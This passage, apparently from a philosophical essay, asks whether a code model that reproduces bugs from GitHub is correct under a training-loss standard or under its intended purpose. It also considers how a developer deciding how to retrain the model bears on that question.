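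A developer who repairs the model faces the same decision, because there is only one set of weights to change. More training on ordinary GitHub code would make the model better at predicting what careless authors write, including their bugs. Fine-tuning on clean code would reduce the bugs but raise the loss on ordinary code. Pluralists can say that the developer should choose according to what the model is for. That is sensible, but it puts the intended purpose above the other standards whenever the model has to be changed. A defender of the training standard can reply that people's purposes affect which question they ask but not its answer, just as a person's reasons for weighing a stone don't affect its weight. On this view, the buggy function would remain a correct prediction whatever the developer did next, but that would be no reason to leave the model as it is.
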